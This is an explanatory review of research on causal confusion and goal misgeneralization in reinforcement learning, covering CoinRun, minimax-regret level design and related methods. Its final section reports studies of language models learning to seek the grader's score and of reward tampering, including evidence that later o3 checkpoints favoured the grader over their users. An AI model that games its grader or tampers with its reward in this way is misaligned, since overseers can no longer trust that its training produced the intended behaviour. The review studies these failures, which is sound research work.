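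EDE was the first method based on learned action values to match or beat the best results on both Procgen and Crafter, two benchmarks that test agents on newly generated levels or worlds. This is strong evidence that exploration can improve generalization beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence about causal confusion, because scores on new levels can improve for many reasons. For example, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which simple changes to network architecture and greater scale often improved generalization on Procgen.

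Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, explicitly link exploration to spurious correlations. In their example, an agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to move to the centre. Each starting point has its own background colour. If the agent always goes straight to the centre, it can predict the right move from the colour alone. If it first wanders to the other ends, it sees each colour with all four correct moves, and the correlation disappears. But the test uses a white background, which never appears in training however much the agent explores, so the network still has to respond sensibly to an unfamiliar colour.

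The same researchers also report the best evidence against exploration as a simple fix. They added random steps to the stored experience of a DQN agent in the Four Rooms gridworld. The agent performed slightly better in new layouts, but its estimates of how valuable its actions were became less accurate on average. A DQN agent estimates an action's value partly from its own estimate for the next state, which may be poor if it has rarely acted there. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that wrong estimates can create new spurious correlations between what the agent sees and the reward it expects.

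Their solution, also called Explore-Go, starts every training episode with pure exploration, then has the agent try to solve the task from wherever it ended up. This gives the agent practice in unusual states and keeps its value estimates more accurate. In Four Rooms, Explore-Go did significantly better in new layouts than every method they compared it with, and it improved test results with several learning algorithms in other environments. They acknowledge that the experiments don't fully isolate the trade-off between wider coverage and accurate values, and most of the tasks involve reaching a particular state.

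Agents can also learn how to explore before they enter a new environment. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), agents practised on goals they set for themselves in one small gridworld, then had 20 episodes to adapt to other layouts. On a task that required moving an obstacle, unlocking a door and picking up an object, the best version averaged 0.43, compared with 0.02 for random behaviour. These averages cover only four runs, and the results varied a lot between runs. Such an agent can collect new evidence after conditions change, but this doesn't help if its first mistake is already a serious one.

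Ordinary training may instead discourage exploration. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that standard RL made language-model agents explore less in unfamiliar puzzles such as Sokoban and Sudoku. Their chance of succeeding on a single attempt rose slightly, but their chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts kept falling. The study did not test for causal confusion, but the reduced exploration resembles the habits that cause policy confounding.

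### When the revealing test is too costly

In the corridor, a mistaken press loses one point, but other tests can do more harm. To find out whether arm pain or a heart attack makes a case urgent, a triage system could safely give routine care to patients with minor arm injuries. The complementary test would give routine care to patients who have heart attacks without arm pain, and some of them might die.

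Heavy penalties can also stop an agent from exploring in a simulation. To collect data in the traffic gridworld, Gupta and colleagues first had to train an online agent. It stayed where it was until the episode ended, because moving could incur many penalties before it reached the goal. They had to add rewards to encourage it to move.

If developers have a simulator, they can create the revealing situations instead of waiting for the agent to reach them. Gajcin and Dusparic's ReCCoVER method does this to check a trained agent for causal confusion before deployment. It first finds critical states, which the agent values more highly than any state it could move to next. In each one, it sets a single feature to a new value and keeps the change if the resulting state is rare in the agent's experience. It then runs the agent from there for a few steps.

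A poor result could just mean that the change made the task impossible, so ReCCoVER compares the agent with alternative policies that ignore certain features. These policies are trained together in one network, using the masking technique of de Haan and colleagues. If one of them does much better in the same situation, ReCCoVER reports causal confusion and suggests the features that policy used.

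Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on agents they had deliberately trained to be confused. In a taxi task, the agent relied on a description of the passenger that normally matched the destination. ReCCoVER examined 16 critical states and reported confusion in four, all at the moment of drop-off and one for each possible destination. In a traffic task, the agent copied the vehicle in front, and ReCCoVER reported confusion at the traffic light, where that vehicle drove through on red. After they retrained both agents to use the suggested features in the affected states, ReCCoVER found no further confusion.

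The method found the confusion the researchers had introduced, but they had also narrowed the search. They considered only four sets of features in the taxi task and three in the traffic task, although even five features allow 32 sets. They also worked out by hand which parts of each task needed the correction. Both tasks gave the agent a short list of named features, so the method would need another way to find and change the relevant features in a camera image.

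## Can this prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal?

The confused CartPole agent could no longer balance the pole after it lost its misleading features. An agent can also fail while keeping its skills, if it uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which they call goal misgeneralization, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

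Their main example is CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

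PPO trains two components, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. On 950 test images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers then made the end wall passable, the actor continued through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value something closer to reaching the wall, so describing the agent as having a single goal is a simplification.

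The formal definition requires a low test reward and behaviour that looks goal-directed. For a trajectory $\tau$, this second condition is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau),$$

on average over the test. The left side is the probability of the trajectory under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, and the right side is its probability under a mixture of simple fixed rules. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on artificial paths through a 20×20 grid. It classified paths to the goal's old location as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, but gave only 0.0674 to paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching what the agents did.

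*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extends the idea beyond RL and adds the condition that the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new situation. A system counts as capable if a little tuning would make it do the task well. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed that bot expertly and kept losing points, scoring worse than if it had stood still, even though it could observe its own reward.

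### Where the two problems overlap

The CoinRun agent is causally confused because it relies on a location that accompanied the reward and ignores the coin that produced the reward. But causal confusion and learning the wrong goal can each occur without the other. The CartPole agent, for example, was causally confused but wasn't competent at anything in the test.

In Keys and Chests, another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Keys are a real cause of reward in this game, but the agent went on valuing them after it had enough. A method that only separates causes from correlates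 would not catch that mistake.

Two gridworlds in Shah and colleagues' paper show when more experience of the same environment is enough. In the first, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and behaved correctly. In the second, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly everything, and it learned to leave some trees standing only after this had left it with almost no reward for a long period. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

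### Why the levels themselves must change

In CoinRun, staying longer or exploring more would not help, because in every training level the coin lies at the end and the episode stops when the agent touches it. "Touching the coin gives 10" and "reaching the end gives 10" predict the same reward for every policy. As with the added features in CartPole, the agent cannot tell the two apart through any exploration strategy, so someone has to supply levels in which they differ.

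When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply, and more such levels reduced it further. The original 100,000 levels had already varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

The same researchers also found cases in which a little variation was not enough, or was the wrong kind. In a maze game, they placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. Agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. In another version, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so location was no guide. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Random placement had removed location as a misleading cue, but colour and shape still appeared together, so the reward in training left it unclear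 which of them the designers meant.

New levels may be useful even without rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward information there, and reports that it generalized correctly. This still requires access to levels where achieving one of the two goals doesn't also achieve the other.

### Looking for what stays the same

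Developers with several environments can compare them. A causal relation should hold in all of them, whereas a spurious correlation may vary. Suppose the coin lies at the end in 90% of the levels in set A and 50% of those in set B. Touching the coin earns 10 in both sets. Reaching the end earns an average of 9 in set A and 5 in set B, so only the first relation is stable. Statisticians call the search for stable relations invariant causal prediction.

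*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020), by Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, applies this search to RL. Four of the five authors of the 2021 exploration paper worked on it, all except Jiang. In a block MDP, the agent receives observations such as images, and each observation can come from only one underlying state. The researchers propose two methods:

- **Selecting variables.** If the state already consists of separate variables and the relations are linear, the method first finds variables that predict reward in the same way in every environment. It then looks for the causes of those variables, and continues until it has all the causal ancestors of reward. Under suitable conditions it finds exactly the right set, at a confidence level the user chooses.
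- **Learning a representation.** For richer observations, a neural network learns a summary of the state, and training pushes it towards summaries that support the same predictions in every environment. This doesn't require linear relations or ready-made variables.

The exploration methods can test only the hypotheses the agent considers. The variable-selection method addresses this weakness by comparing data from environments that already differ, so the agent doesn't need to choose which test to run. But the comparison can rule out a non-causal relation only if that relation changes between environments. If sets A and B differ only in their scenery, and the coin always lies at the end, both relations give 10 in both sets and both look causal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant prediction might reduce goal misgeneralization, but they did not test it.

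### Letting an algorithm choose the levels

Minqi Jiang's later research includes a different approach called unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm selects the training levels while the agent learns. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced one such method, robust prioritized level replay. It keeps a store of levels and alternates between two steps. In one, it samples new levels and estimates how far the agent falls short of the best it could do on them. In the other, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. The levels with the largest estimated shortfalls stay in the store.

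*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), by Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, treats exploration more broadly as the problem of finding data worth learning from, and argues that this problem arises in supervised learning as well as in RL.

The shortfall is called regret. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ with reward function $R$, it is

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

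where $V^{R}$ is the expected total reward. Regret is a better guide than a low score, because an algorithm that looked for low scores could fill the training with mazes nobody can solve. In an unsolvable maze the best possible score is also low, so the regret is zero.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked whether selecting levels by regret would stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. The fraction of such levels in training is $\alpha$, and all total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

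Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels and stops within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best average. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with this agent. This can happen, for example, when 1% of levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02. The theorem doesn't show how likely this outcome is, which depends on what the network learns most easily.

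The second theorem concerns training that minimizes the agent's regret on the mix of levels that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\; G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any probability distribution over the available levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix, including whichever one it meets after training. Rare levels no longer get lost in an average.

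The guarantee holds only if the levels met later are among those available for training, the reward is correct in them, and the optimization succeeds. To see how far current methods fall short, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0.001% to 10%. Cheese usually lay in the top left corner in one game and on a dish in another, and the third was a version of Keys and Chests. They compared ordinary training on random levels with Jiang's replay method and with ACCEL, which also edits stored levels to make similar new ones.

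Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid goal misgeneralization in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower values. They did better because, in most cases, they trained the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would have. When given the exact best possible score for each level, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every positive $\alpha$ tested, down to one level in 100,000.

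That knowledge came from a program that solved each maze, which is rarely an option outside toy problems. The practical alternative is to estimate regret as the agent's highest score so far in a level minus its current average score there. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made ACCEL worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in this game had 10 keys and only 3 chests, so the agent seldom got a high score by chance. If the agent has always wasted its time on keys in a level, its best and current scores there are both low, so the estimated regret is close to zero and doesn't reveal the mistake.

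The replay method also can't store levels that never appear. At $\alpha = 0$, it has the same problem as exploration in the original CoinRun levels. ACCEL could succeed at $\alpha = 0$ when its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese. But the researchers had to choose which edits to allow, so this shifts part of the problem back to the designers.

Selecting levels can also mislead the agent about how common things are. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), another of Jiang's papers, studies this problem, in which the curriculum itself causes a distribution shift. In an invented example, pressing a button earns 1 if a hidden fuse is intact and loses 1 if it is broken, while walking past earns nothing. The fuse is intact in 80% of real cases, so an agent that can't see it should press every time and earn 0.6 on average.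 Always pressing has no regret when the fuse is intact and a regret of 1 when it is broken, so a regret-based method selects levels with broken fuses. If 60% of the training levels have one, pressing loses 0.2 on average and the agent learns to walk past.

Even perfect minimax regret training gives a poor result here. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret presses half the time, which gives it a regret of 0.5 in either case, and it earns only 0.3 in real use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for this by weakening their guarantee when the agent can't see everything about its level, so that it includes the regret no single policy can avoid.

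### What variety may leave behind

Diverse training is meant to prevent goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues also list it as a precondition for the problem, because without it an agent doesn't learn skills that still work when the environment changes. Whether more diversity leads to the right goal depends on which wrong goals it rules out.

Seeking reward may be an especially hard wrong goal to exclude. In RL for language models, a program or another model, called the "grader", often assigns the reward. A reward-seeking model tries to produce whatever the grader will score highly, whether or not its developers intended it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations including OpenAI and Anthropic, presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits spread during training. The framework predicts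 that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has a separate trick for each task, and also a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. The habit starts with a thousandth of the weight of any one trick. Each round of training on a task multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeds there by 1.1. After 100 rounds on one task, the trick and the habit have grown equally, so the trick still has 1,000 times the habit's weight. If the 100 rounds are instead split evenly over ten tasks, each trick grows only in its own ten rounds, by a factor of 2.6. The habit grows in all 100, by a factor of almost 13,800, and ends up with about five times the weight of any one trick.

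This assumes that the habit works as well as the tricks, and that what the model learns about it in one task carries over fully to the others. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a more developed toy model, in which enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. The same arithmetic would also favour an honest general habit, such as working out what the user needs. Variety puts narrow tricks at a disadvantage, but it doesn't determine which of two general strategies the model learns when both earn the same reward.

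*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that spread although the reward doesn't target them, using an equation that George Price devised for natural selection. In its simplest form, the average level $\bar z$ of a trait changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ measures how strongly selection favours each individual, or here each output. A covariance is the same whether the trait produces the success or only accompanies it, so a spurious correlate can spread as readily as a cause.

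Moving the coin breaks the link between location and reward, but no change of task can break the link between the grader's score and reward, because that score is the reward. Regret-based selection doesn't solve this either, because a model that always gets the highest possible score has zero regret in every level, including those where the grader is wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reliable reward in distinguishing levels, and that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. Better grading could remove particular errors that a reward-seeking model would exploit, but wherever the grading is right, reward-seeking and the intended behaviour still earn the same score.

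This goes beyond the problem's original definition, in which the training reward is correct and the misguided agent later scores badly on it. But the categories can overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, as a possible form of goal misgeneralization.

The evidence that RL produces reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a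 reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The o3 result doesn't test the prediction that task variety is responsible for reward-seeking, because the training run did not vary the diversity of tasks while holding everything else fixed.
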